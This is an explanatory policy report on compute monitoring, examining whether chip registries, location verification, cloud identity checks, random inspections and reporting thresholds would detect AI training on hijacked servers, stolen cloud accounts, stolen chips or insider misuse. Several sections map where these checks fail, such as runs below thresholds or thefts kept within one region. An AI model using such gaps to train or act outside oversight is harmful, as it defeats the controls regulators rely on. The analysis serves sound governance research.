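# Stolen computing capacity and AI training: what compute monitoring would and would not see

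## Training, computing power and the forms of unauthorised use

Compute monitoring means overseeing AI development by tracking the computing power, or compute, that goes into it. The most capable AI models need enormous amounts of compute. It comes from specialised chips that a handful of firms make and data centres hold by the thousand, so large groups of these chips are comparatively easy to find and count. Governments have written some rules on this basis and researchers have proposed many more, mostly assuming that developers buy or rent their hardware. But people can also use computing capacity without its owner's consent. Intruders take over machines, thieves steal cloud accounts or the chips themselves, and employees run private jobs on company hardware. Whether monitoring would detect a model trained this way depends on how much compute the training needs and which facts about a chip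 someone records.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers. The training software gives the model an example, such as a passage of text with the next word missing, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. The first and broadest stage, called pretraining, lasts weeks or months for a leading model and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

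Fine-tuning trains a working model further on a smaller, chosen body of material, such as a collection of radiological images. It is one method of post-training, which is any training that follows the first stage. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards the outputs that succeed. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, which leaves its parameters unchanged.

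A rule of thumb shows why pretraining takes so much more computation than the rest. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, counts about two arithmetic operations per parameter to run one token (a word or piece of a word) forward through a model, and about four more to work backwards from the error to the corrections. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies some 15.6 trillion tokens. Generating a thousand-token answer with the same model needs only the forward part, about 8 × 10^14 operations, which is tens of billions of times fewer than training.

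Fine-tuning takes the same amount of computation per token as pretraining and needs less in total only because it uses far fewer tokens. Erben and colleagues put the fine-tuning of the Llama model at 3.5 × 10^23 operations, about 1% of the pretraining, in what they call an educated guess. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a similar proportion for a much smaller language model, with about 235,000 chip-hours of pretraining and about 4,000 of post-training.

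The ratio varies, though, and has been shifting. Post-training took about 20% of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons step by step, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding model whose post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model. "Training a model" can therefore mean jobs that differ a hundredfold in size, even when the model is the same. Someone who starts from a finished model with downloadable parameters skips pretraining, which usually takes the most compute.

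Pretraining is the largest single job, but that does not mean it uses most of the world's AI chips. Inference takes little compute per answer, but models generate a great many answers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and research and development. Even within research and development, experiments cost more than the runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of those final runs at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% for its competitor MiniMax. Existing legal thresholds nonetheless count training compute and leave out inference, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out.

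### From operations to chips

All these figures use the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A training run is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, usually given in trillions (TFLOP/s).

An accelerator, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), is a chip built for the simple, parallel arithmetic that AI needs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a node as a single computer, which may hold several accelerators, and a cluster as a group of linked nodes that can work together on one task. The links matter because the chips in a training run have to keep exchanging their corrections to the parameters. Nvidia's H100 is the industry's yardstick for accelerators, and the connection between neighbouring H100s carries 900 gigabytes per second, according to Nvidia's specifications.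 Because of this constant exchange, most large runs have depended on chips in one place. Low-communication training methods, in which separate machines exchange updates rarely and in compressed form, have begun to loosen this requirement.

Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a short format that trades precision for speed, by the H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 TFLOP/s, counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

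Developers more commonly train with 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 peaks at 989 TFLOP/s. (Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 for this format too, but that is the speed for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. Anyone who mixes up the two figures is off by a factor of two.) Real runs fall well short of the peak, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The fraction they achieve is the utilisation, and the conversion that Erben and colleagues give is a plain multiplication:

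training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 396 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, therefore needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000. A single H100 would take about 800 years to complete the smaller run.

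| Job | FLOP | H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| All training stages in *EngGPT2* | 5.7 × 10^22 | 17 |
| Fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B (estimate) | 3.5 × 10^23 | 100 |
| Pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| Grok 4, from xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 146,000 |

Grok 4 was the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list as of July 2026. Meta used 16,384 H100s for the Llama model, so the formula's estimate is roughly right.

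The assumption of 40% is somewhat generous. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, so the 10^25 run would need about 5,900 chips at 20% and 2,000 at 60%. Denain and Wu assume only 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections. A longer run needs fewer chips, and 10^25 FLOP spread over a full year would need about 800 H100s. But leading developers usually finish in two to four months, and Erben and colleagues think runs are unlikely ever to last longer than a year.

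### Taking capacity without consent

Unauthorised use takes four forms, illustrated here with hypothetical examples. The first is a hijacked machine, as when an intruder gains remote control of a university's GPU server and runs jobs on it while it stays in its rack. The second is a stolen cloud account, as when a thief signs in with a start-up's leaked password and rents accelerators that are billed to the start-up. The third is stolen chips, such as a crate of them that disappears from a lorry on the way to a data centre. The fourth is insider misuse, as when a cluster administrator starts a private training job on the employer's hardware.

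Two terms from computer security do not correspond neatly to this division. A botnet is a large number of hijacked machines under one operator's control. LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials or exposed servers to run language models at the victim's expense, which is inference and need not involve training. What a thief can do with a stolen password depends on the service it opens. Some cloud services rent out bare hardware, where the thief can choose what to run, including training. Others sell only the answers of a model that the provider runs, so access to them does not give the thief a general-purpose computer to train on.

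A use is unauthorised in this sense when the owner of the hardware has not consented to it. Smuggling is different, because the smuggler has usually bought the chips from a willing seller and is breaking a government's export rule. (A thief may also smuggle stolen chips, in which case both descriptions apply.) A company that lawfully buys hardware and keeps it below a reporting limit has taken nothing from anyone either, whatever its motives. A customer who rents accelerators under a false name but pays the bill has deceived the provider, which is a problem for identity checks, but the provider still agreed to rent out the machines and was paid for them.

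Pooled hardware is the case that most resembles a botnet technically. Many owners connect their machines over the internet for one computation, and the coordinating software may have to cope with slow links and machines that drop out, as it would with hijacked machines. But the owners of pooled hardware have agreed to its use. A successful training run on volunteers' machines shows what scattered hardware can do, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done the same with stolen capacity.

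### What a monitoring scheme can record

A monitoring scheme can record who owns a chip, where it is, who is using it and what it computes. A chip registry lists the holder of each accelerator, with updates when the chip is sold, transferred or disposed of, and may also list its location. Location verification checks where a chip is by timing signals between it and servers at known positions. A know-your-customer rule requires cloud providers to verify who rents their capacity. A scheme can monitor the computation itself through inspectors, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices on or near the chip.

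Even when everybody obeys the law, knowing who owns a chip may not reveal who is using it or where it is. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, so a perfect list of owners would not show who was training what. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company but identified facilities for only 15% of the total.

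Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only two would have cloud providers verify their customers. The proposals therefore cover the user's identity least directly, although it is what changes in a hijack or an account theft.

| Form | Owner | Location | User | Computation |
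|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked machine | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Stolen cloud account | Same | Same | Changes, behind the victim's name | Changes |
| Stolen chip | Same in law, but the thief holds it | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Insider misuse | Same | Same | An authorised person with a private purpose | Changes |

Suppose the hijacked university server holds eight accelerators and stands in a basement in Utrecht, and a registry lists the university as its owner and gives the address. After someone in another country breaks in, the university still owns the server, which is still in the basement. A location check gives the same result as the day before, because the signals travel the same distance. Both registry entries are still true, so no audit of them would find an error.

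The user and the computation have changed, but someone has to be able to detect the change. A know-your-customer rule does not help, because the university is not renting out the server and so has no customer to verify. The training job does affect the server's power draw and network traffic. The university's staff could see that if they looked, but an outside authority could see it only under a scheme that covered small, privately owned machines.

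A stolen cloud account leaves defenders more evidence, because the thief reaches the hardware through a provider that keeps records. The provider's identity check will still lead to the victim, who passed it honestly. But providers also record login times and internet addresses, the type of hardware rented and the hours of use, and Heim and colleagues judge the billing data to be very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. They think providers could probably recognise large-scale training from such data, combined with power and network measurements, without reading the customer's code, though they expect this to be harder when a customer tries to disguise the job. Recognising the training would still not show whether the person using the account had any right to it.

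Stealing the chip itself is the only form of unauthorised use that moves the hardware, so it is the only one a location check could catch directly. Koopmanschap and Barten note that acquiring chips outside the rules, for instance during transport, gets easier as the number needed falls. Their analysis covers only AI accelerators, not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, and does not address whether those other chips could support a violation. A hijacked home computer may not have an entry under any of the four headings.

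## Policy arguments for watching large clusters

Most monitoring proposals deliberately exclude home computers. Their designers expect the most dangerous AI models to come from very large training runs, carried out on specialised chips that fill whole buildings. If both expectations hold, a government can detect the training that matters most by monitoring large clusters, without monitoring everyone else's machines. But each step of this argument needs to be re-examined for cases where someone steals computing capacity instead of buying or renting it.

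### Four properties of computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the case. A developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which others can easily copy once someone publishes it, whereas an accelerator is an object that a company has to manufacture, ship, house and power. Sastry and colleagues also think rules on finished models would come too late on their own, because people can copy a model's weights and run the copy on relatively little hardware. They therefore want governments to watch development as well. They argue that compute is the easiest part of development to watch because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and comes from a concentrated supply chain.

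Large clusters are easier to detect than small ones. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling, which is comparable to the consumption of tens of thousands of American households. The building needs permits and a large grid connection, and it is visible in satellite pictures. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, so satellite pictures do not show whether anyone inside is training a model. At the same power per chip, eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts. The university server in the Utrecht basement is that size, and satellites could not detect it whether or not an intruder was using it.

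Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by pulling out the cable. Sastry and colleagues grant that hackers could in theory exploit someone else's compute, but write that intruders "can easily be expelled once their intrusion is detected", and suggest in a note that monitoring energy and compute use could reveal the intrusion. The owner does have the physical advantage, but detecting the intrusion is the difficult part. It depends on how closely the owner watches the machine, and a university department may watch its server much less closely than Amazon watches a cluster.

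Compute is also a rival good, meaning that two people cannot use the same capacity at the same moment. Someone who runs a job on another person's accelerators slows down or displaces the owner's work, at least when the owner needs the machine. The owner may therefore notice the theft, whereas copying a model leaves the original intact and may go unnoticed. But a regulator hears about the theft only if the owner reports it.

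Quantifiability is simpler. Chips have known speeds and memory, so an authority that knows what a cluster contains can estimate the largest training run possible on it in a given time. The same arithmetic would work for hijacked machines, but the authority would first need a list of them.

A few companies dominate the chip supply chain. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and that Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs. TSMC relies on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Governments could start a chip registry with these companies, recording each accelerator before anyone can hide or steal it.

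### Checking what the chips did

A government that knows where the chips are still does not know what people train on them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find out, with nuclear inspections as a precedent. The built-in software of each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in the chip's memory. The owner would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the owner for the matching transcripts. To check that a transcript is genuine, the two sides would repeat parts of the training on a computer they both trust, so that the inspectors never see the owner's data.

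The random choice works only if the inspectors know about all the chips, so Shavit adds a directory of chip owners. Governments would build it starting from the factories that make the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make sufficiently advanced ones.

The number of inspections follows from a probability calculation. Suppose an owner has C chips, each performing a operations per day, and wants to complete a forbidden run of H operations in T days. This takes at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). The chip must also have saved a fingerprint. If it saves f of them per day on average, the chance of at least one in a monitoring period of T_m days is 1 − e^(−f·T_m). Multiplying the two gives q, the chance that a single inspection finds evidence:

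q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))

To catch the run with probability p, the inspectors need to examine about s chips in every monitoring period:

s = (T_m / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

A larger run uses more chips, so inspectors can find it with fewer checks. Shavit considers a run of about 10^25 FLOP somewhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting the run within a month of its completion. At 1,000 chips per inspector, this would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. (Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of about 20 million leading AI chips, which would double the work at the same chip speed.) Finding a much smaller run, the size of GPT-3 (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP), among ten million H100s would take 2.4 million checks a year,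 equal to about a quarter of the stock.

Shavit's model has two parties, a verifier and a chip owner who may be cheating. It does not separately address hijacked chips or botnets, where a third party uses an innocent owner's chips. Physical theft fits the design better, because inspectors check serial numbers and Shavit proposes an investigation when many of one owner's chips are lost or destroyed.

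The system might still expose some hijacks. If an intruder trained a model on monitored accelerators, the chips would save fingerprints, and the owner would have no transcript to match them. Suspicion would fall on the owner first, since Shavit treats a refusal to supply records as a sign of guilt. But inspectors would have to check one of the hijacked chips. At 232,000 checks a year among ten million chips, they would have about a 17% chance of examining at least one of eight hijacked accelerators within a year, assuming that all eight have the logging software and that the intruder's job ran long enough to leave a fingerprint on each.

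### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Random inspection needs new chip features and a new bureaucracy. Heim and colleagues propose relying on cloud companies, much as governments rely on banks to identify suspicious payments. Cloud companies already control large clusters and keep records about their customers. Under the proposal, they would have four roles.

As securers, the companies protect models, related intellectual property and confidential data from theft. As record keepers, they record who used how much hardware, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to the people who trained it. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and whether the work matches what the customer has declared. To do this, they can add up the capacity a customer has rented and the hours of use, which gives an upper limit on the size of any single job even if the company can't tell what the jobs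 were. As enforcers, they can refuse or cut off access. Heim and colleagues consider blocking an account highly feasible, since it requires no knowledge of the customer's code, but blocking a particular model is not currently possible without looking at the customer's code or data.

Some of the roles fit a stolen account better than others. Heim and colleagues' definition of security covers models and data but does not mention the computing capacity itself. They also say that the provider customarily protects the building, hardware and network, while the customer decides who may log in and with what permissions. A leaked password is therefore largely the customer's responsibility. The provider can still close the account once someone recognises the theft, and its usage records might help detect it. For example, if a start-up that normally rents eight accelerators suddenly rents a thousand,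 the provider has a reason to contact it.

It is less clear whether the proposed oversight would prompt that call, because Heim and colleagues limit it to customers with enough capacity to develop or run frontier models, to spare everyone else the burden. Their scheme would not cover a thief using a smaller amount, though the provider's ordinary checks for fraud and abuse, for which providers already collect usage data, would still apply. Heim and colleagues also think that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not expert, state-backed groups.

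### Few owners and little intrusion

Watching large clusters is attractive in practice because it involves few organisations. Sastry and colleagues count only tens of developers at the frontier, and cite an estimate of about 140 data centres with more than 100 megawatts of power capacity in 2023. More recent counts suggest that outsiders can track much of the hardware without legal powers. Epoch AI, for instance, could name the companies that own about 78% of the leading AI chips.

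The assumption that the largest training runs are physically visible has, if anything, become safer since 2023, because the clusters have grown. At Amazon's ratio of chips to power, the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B would draw about 21 megawatts, and enough H100s to train Grok 4 in 100 days would draw about 186 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real figure may be lower, but a frontier developer still needs an industrial site.

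A scheme that covers only such sites also has little effect on ordinary owners. In 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips that manufacturers produced, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, by the estimate of Sastry and colleagues. They add that enough cloud capacity for a run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million, which no consumer, university laboratory or start-up would be spending. (Their stated prices actually give about $520 million for a run of that size. The $100 million is the cost of 2 × 10^25 operations.)

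Consumer hardware is exempt partly because of these numbers and partly on principle. People's computers contain much of their private lives, and Sastry and colleagues worry that a government with detailed knowledge of everyone's computing could misuse it. Shavit calls policing what individuals run on their own machines "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Neither work treats the exemption as a mistake to correct later. This matters for botnets because a scheme that could recognise a training job on a hijacked home computer would have to be able to see what people do on home computers generally.

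There is also a technical reason. Shavit gives a link speed of 64 gigabytes per second for the RTX 4090, a leading gaming card of the time, which is about a fourteenth of the H100's. Large-scale training on gaming cards was therefore slow and expensive, but neither work rules it out. Sastry and colleagues write that no basic fact prevents people from linking many gaming GPUs to train a model, and that governments might then have to rely more on tools other than compute governance. Shavit suggests looking for the data centres themselves, regulating the network switches that join weakly connected chips, or fitting consumer chips with extra monitoring hardware. Those measures would help with a warehouse full of gaming cards, but much less with cards in thousands of homes, where there is no data centre to find and the owners already use ordinary internet connections.

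### When one large site becomes many small ones

Low-communication training casts doubt on another premise, that a large run needs a large site. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described massively decentralised training as technically infeasible, but warned that progress would make compute somewhat less governable each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption of centralised training "increasingly fragile" and cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. It warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if such methods keep scaling up.

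Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a limit on training. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, because several sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a forbidden run that would be too large for any one of them. They assume that a well-resourced government is trying to cheat in secret, so a regulator worried about ordinary companies might need less monitoring.

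Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Chips come through a narrow supply chain, and a record of them remains useful even when their owners spread them over many sites. Inspectors could visit data centres and install cameras to check that declared chips stay there, or future chips could report their own location. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, likewise concludes from simulations that thresholds for clusters leave a gap, which chip registries, whistleblowing and inspections can help close.

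This shift helps more with hidden purchases than with hijacks. Extending inspections to smaller sites would bring in more universities and medium-sized companies, whose servers an intruder might use, and an on-site inspector could look at the workload. But a server-room camera or a location check would show nothing unusual during a hijack. Scher and Thiergart also expect inspectors to exclude chips that do not count as AI chips, as American export controls do, so inspections would still not cover home computers.

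### Does partial control achieve anything?

A more general objection is that governing AI through compute targets the wrong thing. *It's Just Distributed Computing*, by Mueller, argues that the label "AI" covers many kinds of machine learning rather than a single technology. These run on a worldwide system of networked computers and devices, and primitive forms of AI have existed since the digital computers of the 1950s. On this view, AI is something that distributed computing does in general. Governing it through compute would therefore require total control of distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

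The demand for total control follows only if all computers are about equally useful for the training that governments worry about, and at present they are not. Frontier developers need very large numbers of specialised accelerators with fast links, which are a tiny part of the world's computing hardware. A botnet, which pools ordinary machines around the world, is therefore a weaker example for Mueller than it seems. A government can register the accelerators without registering every laptop, and it will learn about some large runs even if it misses others. Heim and colleagues make a similar point with selective tax audits, which are useful although the tax office does not examine every return.

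Sastry and colleagues also argue that monitoring the organisations with the most hardware gives society some warning of new capabilities, and time to build defences before those capabilities spread to hardware that nobody monitors. Better algorithms and chips lower the cost of any given level of capability every year, so small groups will eventually be able to train models that once needed a huge cluster. But as long as more compute produces better models, the most capable ones will still come from the few organisations with the most hardware.

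So the reply to Mueller succeeds against the claim that compute governance must control everything or fail, but with a condition, which Shavit states most clearly. The system would not cover consumer chips or older accelerators that lack the required security features, and companies had sold hundreds of thousands of those accelerators by 2023. These unmonitored chips set a lower limit on the size of training run that inspectors can reliably detect. For example, if people could combine enough of them to complete 10^24 FLOP in a year, a clean inspection of all registered chips would not rule out a run of that size. How much a botnet weakens the scheme therefore depends on how much useful training its machines could do together, not simply on there being millions of unregistered computers.

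Part of Mueller's criticism still holds. Some potentially harmful systems need little compute, and Sastry and colleagues concede that their approach would not reliably reach them. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of their figure for models like GPT-4. They also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. A single hijacked machine could be enough for a job that small, and even a perfect record of large clusters would not help.

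For larger jobs, inspectors might want to know two things. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calls them completeness and correctness, terms it takes from arms control. Completeness means that inspectors have accounted for all GPUs that could train a model, and correctness means that people are using the known chips as declared. The case for watching large clusters is mainly that inspectors can achieve completeness for the chips that matter most. Stealing an accelerator from its rack makes the inspectors' count incomplete. If someone hijacks a server or steals a cloud account, the count is still complete, but the chips are no longer being used as declared, possibly without the owner's knowledge.

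Analysts can identify this difference from the properties of chips, and can estimate the rough size above which a run on bought or rented hardware would be hard to hide. Investigators need records of actual intrusions to learn how many accelerators intruders already control and whether those intruders want to train models on them.

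## What reporting and chip-tracking rules would record of a theft

Rules on AI and computing power place duties on the developers of large models, the owners of large clusters, cloud companies or chip exporters. A theft of computing capacity changes the official record only if it alters a fact that one of these parties has to report and that party notices. The rules differ widely in their size limits and legal force, and several are still drafts.

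### Duties on developers

The EU AI Act's reporting duty starts at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against intruders and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

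California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to models above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Rahman lists its main duties as transparency, incident reporting and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. The incidents developers must report are dangerous events involving the model itself, such as a theft of the weights that leads to people getting hurt, and do not include the theft of computing capacity.

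In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to describe their security and risk management. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In all three cases the duty falls on whoever trains the model. If the capacity is stolen, that person is the thief, who would have to file a notice describing a crime. The university whose server an intruder uses has not developed a model and has nothing to declare. A thief who keeps the finished model private may not even count as a provider under the EU Act, since the model never reaches the market. (These are inferences from the wording of the laws, which do not discuss stolen capacity.)

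Insider misuse is less clear-cut, because the employer owns the hardware and a regulator might treat it as the developer of whatever its staff train there. But the employer would calculate its training compute from the projects it knows about, so the total would leave out an administrator's private job.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to establish that developers have disclosed every relevant run. A reporting threshold therefore does not help investigators find a model trained on stolen compute, but once they have found it by other means, the thief's failure to report it would be a further offence.

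The eight accelerators in the Utrecht basement would need about a century to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, so an intruder could train on them for years without approaching either threshold.

### Duties on owners of clusters

Executive Order 14110 also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, regardless of how it was used. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, with network links above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that computing power would take between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on whether one counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations. Even the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B was far below the threshold.

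In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn both duties into quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order. Even if the rule had taken effect, the reports would have revealed little about theft. An intruder inside a reported cluster would not change its location or total capacity, and a thief who took a few crates of chips would reduce the total by less than the cluster's ordinary growth in a quarter.

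The strictest proposal sets its limit thousands of times lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Governments would have to register every set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s have, and keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The draft has no legal force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

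They chose 16 partly because of how long a forbidden run would take on unregistered hardware. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. They also wanted a limit that ordinary people would be unlikely to reach, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The university's server, at half the limit, could stay outside the register, and an intruder would need about two weeks on it to reach 10^22 FLOP.

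The draft counts a set of chips as one cluster if the chips share a site, if fast links join them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Read literally, this includes a botnet of three hijacked eight-accelerator servers in three different cities, which would need registering as soon as the intruder made them work on one job. Each owner would be below the limit and unaware of the others. The governments would be responsible for moving the chips into a declared facility, although they wouldn't know about the cluster either. Article V of the draft, on bringing chips together, forbids people to network small sets of chips past the limit but gives no procedure for cases where someone other than the owners did it.

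Gaming cards could fall under the same definition, which includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. In practice, the governments must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters. Scher and colleagues think sites get quite difficult to find below about 100 chips, and they don't propose registering individual loose chips.

### How a chip registry works

A registry identifies each chip by its manufacturer's serial number. The entry lists the manufacturer as the first holder and is updated with each sale to show the new one. Once the chip is in a server, the entry can also give the address and the other chips it connects to. Inspectors can then compare the entries with the chips on site.

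Under the MIRI draft, governments would register the location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of the chips in each covered cluster within 120 days, and update the list at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, which would need approval, and inspectors could watch it. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction. Monitoring would begin in the chip factory, so every new chip would have a record before it reached a buyer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also treats chain-of-custody checks as one way to address hidden clusters.

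*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how far current practice is from this. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many customers buy from server makers such as Dell, or from distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, holds licence applications and export filings. These records show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many it has now. Only one class of foreign data centres, which BIS has approved in advance, has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

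Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners, along with random audits. BIS would pick chips at random and order their holders to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office within a day or two. Meeting the deadline would show that a chip was already in the right country, since there would be little time to bring it back from elsewhere. They argue that the audits would not disrupt data centres much, because technicians already remove chips that fail. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs a year. At that rate, the world's 20 million or so leading AI chips would need about 90,000 replacements a year, so a global registry would need constant correction even without theft.

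If thieves steal a crate of accelerators from a lorry, the registry still names the buyer as holder, which is legally correct even though the buyer no longer has the chips. If the holder reports the loss, the registry can mark the serial numbers as stolen, and anyone who later tries to sell, repair or register those chips risks exposure. If the holder doesn't report it, the discrepancy comes out at the next inventory or when BIS asks for one of the missing chips. Under the MIRI draft, that could take up to 90 days, because Article V sets no shorter deadline for reporting a theft.

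If an intruder hijacks a server, the chip registry remains accurate. The university could still send one of its accelerators to the embassy for inspection, on time and with the right serial number. Removing the accelerator would interrupt the intruder's job, but the embassy staff would find nothing unusual about the chip.

The registries of chip use that Scher and Thiergart describe would have a place for the missing information. In these, a data-centre operator lists the jobs on its machines, whether each one is training or inference, and how large it is. An unexplained job would stand out if the operator's software detected it and the operator entered it honestly. Scher and Thiergart think such a short summary gives no strong guarantee, since nobody reruns the work to check it. The registry also wouldn't help much with insider misuse if the administrator who runs the private job also keeps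 the list.

### How location verification works

Avellar and Grunewald also explain a check that does not depend on anyone's paperwork. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, which it can use to prove its identity. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a short message. The chip answers with a signature that only its own key could produce, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, which sets a limit on the distance:

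greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

If the answer arrives after two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres from the landmark. It may be much closer, because networks rarely use the shortest route and the chip needs time to answer. Measurements from several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap.

The method therefore locates a chip only to within a region. A chip that answers a landmark in Amsterdam within two milliseconds could be in Utrecht or Brussels. This is precise enough for export controls, where the usual worry is a chip that has crossed into China, but a thief who reinstalls stolen chips in the same region might trigger no alarm.

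The location check also works only if the chip is installed and online. Avellar and Grunewald write that a diversion in transit "would not be detectable". The check could still help later, when the stolen chip responds from the wrong region or fails to respond. A missing response is informative only if somebody expects that particular chip to respond, so location verification works best with a registry.

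Much of the technology exists. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed it is developing one based on signal delays, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They accept that capable adversaries could defeat the technology, but consider it one of the more effective ways to check where exported chips are.

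The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on these chips that can show whether anyone has illegally diverted them to "destinations of concern". The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026.

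Location checks are only one way to comply. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as inspections, statements by the companies involved, or signals from the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes the committee's text to the same effect. Its objection that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice seems fair. The choice of method matters even more for stolen chips, since a yearly inventory might reveal a loss months later than a location check would.

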